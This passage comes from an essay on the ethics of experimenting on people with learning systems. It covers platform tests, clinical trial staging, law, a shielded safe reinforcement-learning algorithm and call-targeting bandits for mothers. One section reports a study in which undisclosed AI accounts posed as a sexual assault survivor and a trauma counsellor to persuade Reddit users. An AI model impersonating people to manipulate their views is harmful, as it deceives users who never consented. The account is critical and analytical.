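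The measured effect was tiny, so the case matters more for its method than for any known harm. Even proper consent from all 689,003 people would not have covered everyone the experiment could affect. It tested whether moods spread between friends, and if they do, a gloomier user also makes people outside the test gloomier.

### Moving the news in six countries

In October 2017 Facebook moved posts by publishers and other public pages out of the main feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Users there could see these posts only in a separate feed called Explore, unless the publisher paid to advertise them. Facebook was testing whether people preferred to keep posts by friends separate from public ones. It gave publishers little warning, and its head of news feed explained the test only after they complained. The Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik calculated that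 interactions with the country's 60 largest media pages had fallen to about a quarter of their former level.

Stevan Dojčinović, the editor of a Serbian investigative news site, protested in the *New York Times* that his country's democracy was not a laboratory. Facebook ended the test in March 2018, saying that people had been less satisfied with their feeds, that the change had made important information harder to reach, and that the company had not communicated the test clearly.

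A test on whole countries can capture the effects on publishers, but it also exposes everyone in those countries to the policy. Readers in Slovakia who left Facebook would still have lived in a country whose newspapers had just lost much of their audience.

### Undisclosed AI on a debate forum

The University of Zurich experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments. The accounts posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. According to 9to5Mac, the researchers also tried to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.

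The researchers tested an AI on people who happened to post on the forum, and nobody told these users that they were arguing with software. The researchers measured how often users marked a comment as having changed their view, and reported in a draft paper that the AI succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters. In a later message to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the importance of the subject had made the study necessary.

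Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't follow recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

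Meyer's argument gives this study little support. Neither Reddit nor the university was going to give everyone on the forum AI opponents with invented life stories, so the realistic alternative was to have no such accounts. Many people would also object to giving everyone such opponents, with or without randomisation. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly think that, in earlier scandals, people disliked what the companies did to users, such as lying to them, rather than the experimenting itself.

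### Random grocery prices

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, let shops charge different customers different prices for the same item at the same time. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partners asked 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets simultaneously at one of five stores, and got usable data from 193. Prices differed between shoppers for 74 percent of the items, and the highest price for those items was on average 13 percent above the lowest. At one store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent.

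Instacart told retailers in its marketing that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". The retailers wanted to learn how much customers would pay. Instacart says it assigned prices at random and used no personal data. The volunteers' results are consistent with this, since age, race, gender and income didn't explain the price differences.

Groundwork Collaborative calculates that the variation could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 percent of a typical grocery bill, so it compares a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart picked new prices at random for each order, most of the gap would even out over a year. The volunteers took part in single sessions, so the study can't show whether Instacart did this.

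Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart had offered the service since 2023 and would not say how many customers the service had affected. In December 2025, within weeks of the investigation, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests on its platform. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Instacart, in October 2026 to explain how they set prices. The orders are for a market study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

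### How clinical trials limit exposure

Medicine has the most developed system for deciding whom to test on. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual four phases of clinical testing. Researchers look for a safe dose in a few people, check whether the treatment works, confirm this in a larger trial, and watch for long-term effects after approval. Before a trial starts, regulators and an ethics committee review a written plan.

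Starting with a small trial limits the damage from a bad treatment but also limits what researchers can learn. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in a hundred. A trial with 20 people would harm 0.2 of them on average and have only an 18 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a trial with 300 would harm three on average and have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If doctors gave the drug to a million people without testing it first, it would harm about 10,000.

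Trials also have rules for stopping early. Checking the results often increases the risk of being misled by chance. If researchers compare two equally good drugs, check five times and stop at the first difference that passes the usual 5 percent test, they will wrongly declare a winner about 14 percent of the time. Trial plans therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. Some trials also assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, much as a bandit algorithm does. Chien and colleagues stress that these trials follow rules set in advance, and note that few researchers have adopted such trials.

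The remaining protection is to leave vulnerable people out. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women because of possible harm to the foetus. This spares them the trial's risks, but when the vaccine is ready, they must either go without it or take it with little evidence. Many pregnant women faced this choice in the first months of COVID-19 vaccination, because the main trials had left them out. Chien and colleagues add that women suffer more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials examine differences between the sexes.

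If doctors give the drug to the excluded group anyway, that group gets the untested rollout that Meyer warns about. The same can happen with a learning policy. A platform that keeps teenagers out of its tests protects them only until it launches the winning ranker for everybody. To protect them for longer, it would have to delay their rollout too, or first run a smaller, more careful test with them.

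### What the law covers

In the United States, the main regulations on human research, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. They define research as work meant to produce generalizable knowledge. They don't cover a company that spends its own money on improving its own feed. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rules for drug and medical device trials apply to private companies too. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users for consent to ordinary A/B tests and that users have no protection as research subjects.

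Working with a university doesn't necessarily change this. Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the Facebook study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a similar decision about an experiment with vaccine advertisements in six countries. Meta dealt with the users and gave the researchers only totals, so a board at the University of Texas at Austin approved the study without requiring users' consent. Switzerland's federal law on human research covers studies of disease and the human body, not persuasion on a forum. The Zurich committee's advice was not legally binding.

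US consumer law can apply to companies that mislead their customers. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to estimate what someone will pay. The agency says it can't ban the practice but can act against companies that hide it. Random prices don't fit the definition, but in the draft the FTC also warns retailers against implying that a price is the same for everyone when it varies by individual. A secret price test might fall under that warning.

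EU law has a similar gap. Online sellers must tell consumers when they have used automated decisions to personalise a price, but this rule probably doesn't cover prices set at random. Data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, but that basis need not be consent.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that test a high-risk AI system in real conditions before putting it on the market. They need an authority's approval, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one possible extension. They must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants must usually give informed consent, and they can withdraw. But the list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and leaves out ordinary video feeds and grocery prices. Article 60 also doesn't cover a system that is already on the market and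 keeps experimenting. It requires consent only from participants, so a company testing hiring software wouldn't need consent from someone who lost a job to a participant.

The EU's Digital Services Act does more about effects on people outside a test. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections, media pluralism and other public interests every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If Facebook wanted to repeat its 2017 experiment in Slovakia, the only EU member among the six countries, it would arguably have to assess these risks first. It still wouldn't have to ask Slovaks for consent, and the law wouldn't protect people in the other five countries.

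## Safety when each person is an independent cell

Åslund and Lomuscio turned the staged testing used in clinical trials into a rule that an algorithm must follow while it learns. They assume that how the policy treats one person never affects anyone else. If that holds, a developer can work out the risk to a whole population from the risk to each person.

### From factored models to cells

A *factored MDP* describes the state as a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few others. A model of one mother in ARMMAN's programme might have a variable for whether she listened this week, one for whether her phone works and one for how many weeks pregnant she is. Whether she listens next week could depend on all three, but next week's stage of pregnancy depends only on this week's. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, write the transition probability as a product with one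 term per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′[Xᵢ] | s[Pa(Xᵢ)], a).

Here s[Xᵢ] is the value of variable Xᵢ in state s, and Pa(Xᵢ), the "parents" of Xᵢ, is the set of variables that directly influence Xᵢ.

*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) describes algorithms that use this structure to find better policies with orders of magnitude less data than similar algorithms that ignore it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) proves a regret bound that depends mainly on how many combinations of values can influence each variable, and only logarithmically on the number of joint states.

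Åslund and Lomuscio's *cellular MDP* is a stricter kind of factored MDP. Each person is a *cell* with their own state and action, and no cell's next state depends on any other cell. All cells also share one transition function, P#:

P(**s**′ | **s**, **a**) = ∏ᵢ P#(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ), multiplied over i = 1, …, n.

This is called *cellular independence*. Suppose again that a mother who has stopped listening returns with probability 0.4 after a call and 0.1 without one. If the programme calls one of two such mothers, the probability that both return is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. For three mothers, the earlier model without spillovers needed 12 probabilities, four for each mother. A cellular model uses the same four for every mother, so it needs only four even for 200,000 mothers.

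The model records differences between people in the state of each cell. If a cell's state includes the person's age, the same function P# can give different probabilities for children and adults. Cells also belong to *classes*, such as children or people who have consented, so that a rule can protect some groups more than others.

### Regulators

A *regulator* is an observer, such as an official at a drug agency or a moderator on a platform, who can report a cell's state as safe or unsafe, or stay silent. Each regulator belongs to a cell because the policy may act on regulators too, for instance through a moderator's own feed. The function Cᵢⱼ(· | sᵢ, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of the three responses when the regulator in cell i observes cell j. These probabilities depend on both cells' states, so a moderator whose own views have shifted may report less often.

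A regulator may be silent because it has not looked, so its silence is not evidence of safety. A cell without a regulator counts as one whose regulator is always silent.

Regulators can tell the learner about side effects that nobody listed in advance. For example, a feed's reward might count only clicks, but a moderator can still report that a user is in a harmful state.

### What the developer must know in advance

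The developer knows the number of cells, their possible states and actions, the starting state, the classes and the reward. The transition function P# and the regulators' behaviour C are unknown. The method also requires three pieces of prior knowledge:

- Cellular independence holds, and the developer can record which person received which action.
- Regulators never contradict each other. If one of them might report a state as safe, no other will report it as unsafe.
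- The developer has a safe initial policy. In every state that the population can reach under this policy, the probability of an "unsafe" report is zero.

Åslund and Lomuscio call the assumption about regulators strong. The third assumption can be just as demanding. Doctors usually have a default treatment they know to be safe, but a platform with billions of videos would struggle to find any feed that could never lead to an unsafe report.

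### A cap on how many people come to harm

Complete safety would rule out learning, so the rules limit the probability of harm instead. Let N_g be the number of cells in class g that are in an unsafe state. A typical *regulatory constraint* is

Pr( N_g ≥ j within τ steps ) ≤ q.

The probability that at least j members of the class are unsafe within the next τ steps must be at most q. The window of τ steps allows for harms that take time to appear, such as a drug's toxicity. Åslund and Lomuscio write this rule as [○≤τ (№g ≥ j)]≤q, in a variant of probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how likely a system is to reach certain states. Their definition of ○≤τ joins the steps with "and", which taken literally would limit only the chance that harm occurs at every step, so a rule about harm at any step needs "or" instead.

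Suppose a new treatment is known to have a 10 percent chance of harming each person, and the rule allows at most a 50 percent chance that anyone is harmed. With six people in the pilot, the chance that at least one is harmed is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, so the pilot may go ahead. With seven, it is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, which breaks the rule. The table gives the largest pilot allowed at other levels of risk under the same 50 percent limit.

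| Risk per person | Largest pilot | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 49% |
| 10% | 6 | 47% |
| 5% | 13 | 49% |
| 1% | 68 | 50% |

A rule against any harm becomes much stricter as the population grows. For a treatment given to 1,000 people at once, the risk per person would have to be below 0.07 percent, and establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 4,300 harm-free trials. A regulator could instead choose a higher j, so that the rule limits only the chance of, for example, two or more harms. A treatment with a 10 percent risk could then go to 16 people instead of six.

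The rules can also combine several limits. For example, a platform might allow a 50 percent chance that at least one adult is unsafe, but no chance that any child is.

### How the algorithm learns

Åslund and Lomuscio's algorithm, PE-UCRL (the first two letters stand for "pilot experimentation"), builds on a standard method called UCRL2. That method keeps a *confidence set*, which contains every model of the environment that the data haven't ruled out, and plans as if the most favourable of these models were true. It therefore tries actions that are either good or still uncertain, as UCB does in a bandit problem. It alternates between acting with a fixed policy and computing a new one. PE-UCRL adds four things:

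1. **Pooling.** The learner uses what happens in one cell to estimate what would happen in others. If six people get a treatment for ten weeks, it has 60 observations of the same transition function. With separate estimates it would have ten for each person, and the margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide.
2. **Pruning.** When a regulator reports a state as unsafe, the learner removes the actions that could lead there from its plans. A single report is enough, because regulators never contradict each other. If the report removes something new, the learner makes a new plan immediately.
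3. **A bonus for unreported states.** If the learner has had only silence about a joint state, it adds √(7 log(2|S||A|t/δ) / 2N) to the reward there. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, t is the number of steps so far, δ is the allowed chance of error, and N is how often the learner has tried that action in that state. Apart from the logarithm, the bonus after 100 tries is a tenth of its size after one. It sends the learner to states that regulators have not yet judged.
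4. **A shield.** A *shield* is a program that checks a policy before the learner can use it. This one starts from the last approved policy and goes through the cells in random order. It switches one cell to the new policy, then asks a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of given events, whether the whole population would still satisfy the rule. If not, that cell goes back to its previous policy.

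The planner searches for the best policy under the most favourable model in the confidence set, and the shield tests that policy under the least favourable model.

Suppose ten people start on a safe policy, and the new policy's highest plausible risk, given the data, is 10 percent per person. Under the 50 percent cap, the shield switches six people and rejects the change for the other four. If the pilot's results lower the highest plausible risk to 5 percent, all ten can switch, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40, which is under the cap.

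If a person is still on the initial policy and in their starting state, the shield also sometimes leaves them on that policy at random, with a probability that falls each time. According to Åslund and Lomuscio, this speeds up convergence.

### The safety theorem

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PE-UCRL obeys the regulatory constraint throughout learning. The theorem assumes only the prior knowledge listed above. It holds because the confidence set contains the true model with high probability, and the shield accepts only policies that satisfy the constraint under every model in the set.

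The guarantee involves two probabilities. If δ is 5 percent and q is 50 percent, the developer can be 95 percent sure that the chance of harm stays at or below 50 percent. The learner can also run one pilot after another, each within the cap. If each person faces a 10 percent risk, ten pilots of six people have a 99.8 percent chance of harming at least one person. Dropping the treatment after the first report of harm would keep later pilots from harming more people.

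### The convergence theorem and the price of strict rules

The second theorem says when the learner will also find a good policy. It adds four assumptions:

- Every action has some chance of leading to a state that no regulator would report as unsafe.
- The learner can get from any joint state to any other in a finite average time. The *diameter* D is the longest such time, using the fastest policy for each journey.
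- The regulatory constraint leaves enough room to explore, and the total reward rises whenever one cell's reward rises and nobody else's falls.
- Reporting is complete, meaning that for every state a cell can be in, some regulator has a chance of reporting it as safe or unsafe.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough T, regret is at most of order

D |S| √(T |A|),

ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The comparison is with the best policy that remains after removing unsafe actions, so regret does not include any reward given up for safety.

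The third assumption is needed because strict rules limit what the learner can find out. Åslund and Lomuscio call this a trade-off between *expressivity*, the range of rules society can impose, and *explorability*, the number of states the learner can safely explore. If the population is one person and the rule allows no chance of harm, the learner can never try anything whose safety is unknown, and no algorithm can converge. In a larger population with a looser rule, the learner can test actions on a few people and apply what it learns to everyone.

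When the rules are loose enough, the extra regret from obeying them approaches a constant. The proof first assumes that the developer knows the side effects, and the second theorem extends the result to unexpected ones. Åslund and Lomuscio leave the size of the constant under different rules to future work. A regulator choosing between a 10 percent and a 50 percent cap therefore cannot use the theorem to estimate how much the stricter cap would delay learning.

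### Three other ways to limit harm

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises actions that change what the learner could achieve later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replace the reward R with

R(s, a) − (λ/k) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

where λ sets the size of the penalty and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer adds k auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the learner could get for goal i after taking action a. Breaking a vase makes any goal that involves an intact vase unattainable, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody mentioned vases.

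Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a grid game full of fragile patterns. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP caused 39 percent of the side effects of an ordinary learner and earned 111 percent of its reward. In another task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The penalty shapes the learner's final policy, and Turner and colleagues note that the learner can still make serious mistakes during training. AUP also needs a "do nothing" action, which a feed ranker doesn't have.

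*AlwaysSafe* does protect people during training, but it needs more prior knowledge. Simão and colleagues give each action a cost as well as a reward, and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit. They assume the developer already has an exact model of the variables that affect the cost. For a robot arm that might overheat, this model could track how often the motor has run and leave out the location of the object the arm is reaching for. The algorithm can use the model to find a conservative policy, and it switches to a more ambitious one only when the ambitious policy would stay within the limit under every model in its confidence set. Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never exceeds the limit.

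PE-UCRL does not require advance knowledge of how harm comes about. It also allows a cap on the probability of at least j harms. Such a cap can distinguish one certain harm from a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming 1,000 people, which a cap on expected harms cannot do because the expected number is one in both cases.

The third method removes the learner's incentive to influence certain parts of the state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the state *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to define a good reward for, such as political beliefs. They score each action by its effect on the reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part. In the earlier football example, the ranker gained by turning browsers into fans. If it scores its actions as if browsers' tastes would stay the same, each football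 video loses 0.2 clicks and brings no later gain, so the ranker has no incentive to show them.

This method removes the incentive to cause a change but does not prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues describe a robot hurrying along a riverside path to reach an ice cream. An ordinary learner pushes a person into the river to clear the way. Their learner takes the long way round, but if a random exploratory move knocks the person in, it then takes the short path. They also ran the news simulation of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

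### The three-cell simulations

Åslund and Lomuscio compared these methods with PE-UCRL in the toy recommender described earlier, whose three cells are a regular user, a child and a moderator. The most extreme content brings the highest reward and is the most likely to draw an unsafe report from the moderator. PE-UCRL had to keep the chance of anyone being unsafe two steps ahead to at most 50 percent. They measured the reward and the share of cells in an unsafe state, whether or not anyone had reported it, and averaged the results over at least 20 runs.

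AUP used ten random auxiliary goals, with λ set to 1. AlwaysSafe and path-specific objectives had to leave the child's cell unchanged. These two methods are the same algorithm here, because with independent cells the learner can affect the child only through the child's own feed. The baselines were PE-UCRL without pruning or the shield, and a more sophisticated method without formal guarantees.

In the *reset* variant, where the system always returns to its starting state, PE-UCRL caused few side effects at first and even fewer by the end. It was the only method to reach the best reward. AUP and the AlwaysSafe version kept side effects at an acceptable level but earned less reward, while both baselines caused many side effects. However, PE-UCRL learned slowly and did worse than the AlwaysSafe version in the early steps.

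In the *deadlock* variant, where the most extreme state is permanent, PE-UCRL kept side effects within the acceptable level but did not reduce them over time. AUP and AlwaysSafe also kept them bounded, while under the baselines they approached the maximum. Åslund and Lomuscio suspect, but have not tested, that PE-UCRL would no longer depend on resets if it also had to preserve a way back to the starting state, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

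The researchers built both simulated environments to satisfy the model's assumptions, so the results confirm that the algorithm behaves as the theorems predict when those assumptions hold. The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence because each method followed a different rule. For example, a learner that is forbidden to alter the child's cell cannot discover a better feed for the child. AUP's results also depend heavily on λ. In SafeLife, its learner stopped moving when the penalty was too large.

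### Larger populations

It is feasible to list every joint state for three cells, but the convergence bound grows exponentially with the number of people. Suppose each person has two states and two actions, so n people have 2ⁿ joint states and 2ⁿ joint actions. If the learner can lose at most 1 per step, the bound is informative only once the number of steps, T, exceeds about D² × 8ⁿ. For three people that is 512 × D² steps. For ten people it is about a billion times D², or more than 20 million years of weekly decisions. The time needed to plan and verify each new policy also depends on the number of joint states.

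Some of this growth probably comes from the proof and not from the problem itself. For factored MDPs, Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, prove a bound of order

D (l + m√W) √(TL),

where m is the number of state variables, l the number of separate parts of the reward, W the number of values a variable can take, and L the number of combinations that can influence each variable or part of the reward. With ten people as above, this is about 48 D√T, compared with roughly 33,000 D√T for PE-UCRL. Pooling evidence across identical cells should reduce the loss further, but neither bound takes it into account.

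Xu and Tewari's algorithms have no safety rule, and they assume access to a planner that can solve any factored MDP, although no planner is both efficient and accurate for all of them. Checking a safety rule can be easier than planning. If each person's treatment depends only on their own state, the chance of any harm can be calculated from a simple product, as in the six-person pilot, and the shield would not need to list the joint states. FMAI, a lab at Imperial College London, has released a tool that builds shields from separate parts, though it is designed for several learners acting separately.

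The assumption that the learner can get from any joint state to any other may also fail in large populations. Xu and Tewari give an example with two independent, identical cells. Each has four states, numbered 0 to 3, in a circle, and every action moves a cell one place forwards or backwards. Both cells move at every step, so the sum of their numbers stays even or stays odd. A pair that starts at (0, 0) can never reach (0, 1), so the diameter is infinite and the second theorem doesn't apply, even though a learner could easily learn each cell on its own.

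A finite diameter can still be very large. If each of ten people is in some rare state a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all ten are in that state at the same time only once in ten billion steps on average.

### Silent and mistaken regulators

If regulators never report on a state, the learner cannot find out whether that state is safe, so it cannot converge. The assumption of complete reporting rules this out, but it requires only some chance of a report, so learning can still be very slow. If a moderator reviews one user in 10,000 each week, a harmful state that one user reaches may go unreported for years.

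The safety theorem doesn't assume complete reporting, but a state counts as unsafe only if regulators could report it as such. When the Chinese video platform's sleep reminders led people to stay up later, a moderator who checked only for offensive videos would have had nothing to report, so PE-UCRL could have satisfied its safety rule while people lost sleep.

Because one report is enough to remove an action, a mistaken report can permanently rule out a harmless action. If 100 moderators each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a state, and their errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Requiring several reports would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real harm, and the theorems do not cover that change. In 2024 Åslund and Lomuscio were studying regulators who disagree or are manipulated by the learner, but they do not seem to have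 published the results.

### People who differ

Pooling works only between people who are alike in every way that affects the outcome. Suppose a drug harms 1 percent of most patients but 30 percent of those with kidney disease, who make up 5 percent of the population. If the state leaves out kidney disease, the learner estimates an overall risk of about 2.5 percent. It calculates a 14 percent chance that the drug will harm at least one of six patients. If all six come from a kidney clinic, the true chance is 88 percent.

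Adding kidney disease to the state corrects this, but trials on other patients then provide no evidence about people with the disease. Each added characteristic divides the data again, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 kinds of people. A method that assumed some similarity between kinds could learn faster, but the cellular model treats any two people as either identical or unrelated.

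This also limits how well a strict rule can protect a vulnerable class. If the state records age and the rule allows no chance of harm to a child, the shield can't use tests on adults, however many, to verify that a new feed is safe for children, so children keep the initial policy indefinitely. That may be the right choice when the initial policy serves them well, but otherwise the stricter rule leaves them worse off, much as excluding pregnant women from vaccine trials can leave those women worse off.

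## People linked only by a shared budget

Two people can respond independently to a policy and still be linked by its operator's limited budget. A call to a mother in Mumbai doesn't change the behavior of a mother in Pune whom she has never met. But ARMMAN has 200,000 mothers to reach and can make only about 1,000 calls a week, so each call to one mother leaves one fewer for the others.

The transition probability is still a product, as under cellular independence, although each person may now have their own transition function. The link is in the limit on actions:

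Σᵢ aᵢ ≤ K in every round.

Here aᵢ is 1 if person i gets help and 0 otherwise, and K is the number of people the operator can help at once. This is the restless bandit that SAHELI uses. It has no spillovers in the earlier sense, because a mother's outcome depends only on her own calls, but her chance of getting a call also depends on everybody else. If 500 mothers who would benefit more enrol next week, she may lose her place on the list even if nothing in her own life has changed.

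### The Whittle index

Finding the exact best policy for a restless bandit is PSPACE-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method and there probably isn't one. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut. Imagine that the planner earns a subsidy λ each week for every person it leaves alone. With no subsidy, it would call anyone who gained at all, and with a huge one it would call nobody. A person's *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy that makes the planner indifferent:

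W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }.

Q_λ is the total future reward, including subsidies, that the planner expects after taking an action in state s. Each week the programme calls the K people with the highest indices. The planner can compute each person's index from that person's model alone, so 200,000 mothers require 200,000 small calculations instead of one over 2^200,000 joint states.

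Consider three mothers who are all listening at the moment, with invented numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that calls help only mothers who are still listening and that later weeks count as much as the next one. Let d be a mother's chance of stopping next week without a call, c her chance of stopping with one, and r her weekly chance of coming back by herself once she has stopped. A call raises her chance of still listening next week by d − c. Being a listener instead of a non-listener is an advantage that shrinks by a factor of 1 − d − r each week, so it is worth 1/(d + r) weeks of listening in total. The index is therefore

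W = (d − c) / (d + r).

| Mother | Stops without a call (d) | Stops with a call (c) | Returns by herself (r) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0.14 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.22 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.60 |

If the programme can make only one call, a rule based on risk would select A, who is the most likely to stop. A rule based on next week's gain would select B, whose risk falls by 20 points. The Whittle index selects C, who is unlikely to stop but would probably stay away for months if she did, whereas B usually comes back without help.

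Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated populations that mixed mothers like B and C. The rule based on next week's gain sometimes did worse than calling people at random, while the index rule did well throughout. They also cite a proof that the index rule approaches the best possible average reward as the population grows. For small groups, it is only a good approximation.

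### The first trial with mothers

Mate and colleagues ran the seven-week trial mentioned at the start, in which the learned policy cut lost engagement by 32 percent. They randomly divided the 23,003 mothers into three groups of almost equal size. In one, the index determined whom to call. In another, health workers called mothers in order of enrolment. The third got no calls from the programme, though mothers in every group could request one.

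The researchers counted how many fewer mothers were listening each week than at the start, and added up the weekly losses. The group without calls lost 1,944 mother-weeks of listening. Choosing whom to call by the index prevented 622 of these losses, and calling in order of enrolment prevented 101. Each of those two groups got about 225 calls a week, so the average call preserved about 0.39 weeks of listening under the index and 0.06 in order of enrolment.

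Computing the indices required an estimate of how each mother would respond to a call, but most mothers had never received one. The researchers used records to sort 4,238 earlier mothers into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called, then pooled the effects of calls within each cluster. A second model assigned new mothers to clusters using registration details such as age, income and phone ownership. With two states per cluster, the system needed only 80 index values.

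In the first week, the index selected only mothers who had stopped listening, and they all came from four clusters. By week seven, 31 percent of them were listening again, compared with 14 percent of the non-listeners called in order of enrolment. This difference overstates the effect of the calls, because the algorithm selected mothers it predicted would come back. The comparison between the randomised groups doesn't have this problem.

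The 32 percent reduction in lost listening depends on the budget. The trial called about 3 percent of a group each week, roughly six times the share that 1,000 weekly calls could reach among 200,000 mothers. With fewer calls per mother, the total reduction would probably be smaller, even if each call did more good because it went to someone nearer the top of the list.

### Later trials and deployment

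*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two follow-up trials, one with 44,000 mothers in January 2022 and one with 15,000 that May. Neither found a significant gain in listening. The model predicted mothers' behaviour more accurately in May 2022 than in the successful 2021 trial, but the calls achieved less. When a programme can call only 175 people a week, as in the May trial, errors near the top of the ranking matter much more than errors about the thousands of mothers ranked too low to be called.

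The researchers responded with *decision-focused learning*, which trains the model to produce a good call list instead of accurate forecasts. Training scores the model by estimating from past records how much listening its list would have produced. The project review by Verma and colleagues describes a trial with 9,000 mothers in three equal groups. Compared with no calls, the new method reduced lost engagement by 31 percent and the older method by 10 percent. Each of the two methods had 300 calls a week for six weeks, enough to call up to 60 percent of the mothers in its group.

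ARMMAN began using SAHELI in its regular work in April 2022, and the project ended in the summer of 2025 after serving more than 350,000 mothers. The trials make it likely that a well-trained index can beat calling people in order, but the gain varied so much between trials that 30 percent seems a good result rather than a typical one.

### From listening to health

SAHELI rewards listening, but ARMMAN aims to improve health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether the calls also change what mothers know and do. They enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and randomised each cohort into a group that could get calls and a group that could not. The index selects an unusual set of women, so comparing those selected for calls with the whole control group would have been misleading. The researchers ran the same ranking on the control group, recorded which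 women it would have selected, and compared women with nearly equal indices.

Months later, interviewers asked the women 23 questions about health and the programme, without knowing which group each woman was in. The researchers highlight three improvements, all in the first two cohorts.

| Answer | Without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
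| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The third question is an odd measure of knowledge. The researchers treat it as a sign that a mother has kept track of her baby's weight, but the score counts only answers of 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly remembers a lower weight gets no credit. Almost all the women in both groups said they knew the weight.

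This is weak evidence of better health. If the calls had no effect and the 23 answers were independent, there would be about an 8 percent chance of at least two results favouring the calls as strongly as the calcium result, or about 3 percent if one of them also had to be as strong as the birth weight result. The third cohort showed no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to its already high listening. The survey also excluded the 23 percent of women in the treatment group who never answered the health worker's call, while the control group still included women who wouldn't have answered. Women who pick up the phone may be more careful about supplements anyway. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which probably reduces this difference, but matching on the index doesn't remove it.

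The 2026 project review repeats these findings and describes the link from listening to behaviour as confirmed, which overstates the evidence. Nobody has yet shown that the calls reduce illness or deaths.

### Testing travellers at the Greek border

SAHELI could learn from the records of earlier mothers, but in the summer of 2020 Greece had no comparable records of COVID-19 among tourists, and infection rates could change within days. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, which chose whom to test at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November. At the peak, Eva handled about 42,000 travel forms a day, and Greece could test about one arriving household in six.

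Travellers filled in the form at least a day before they arrived. Eva grouped them into types, mostly by country, and made a region a separate type if recent results showed it to be riskier. Every day it estimated the share of infected travellers in each type, pulling estimates based on few tests towards the average. It then gave each type a score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it, and used the scores to allocate the tests available at each entry point. It set no fixed quota for exploring types with uncertain infection rates.

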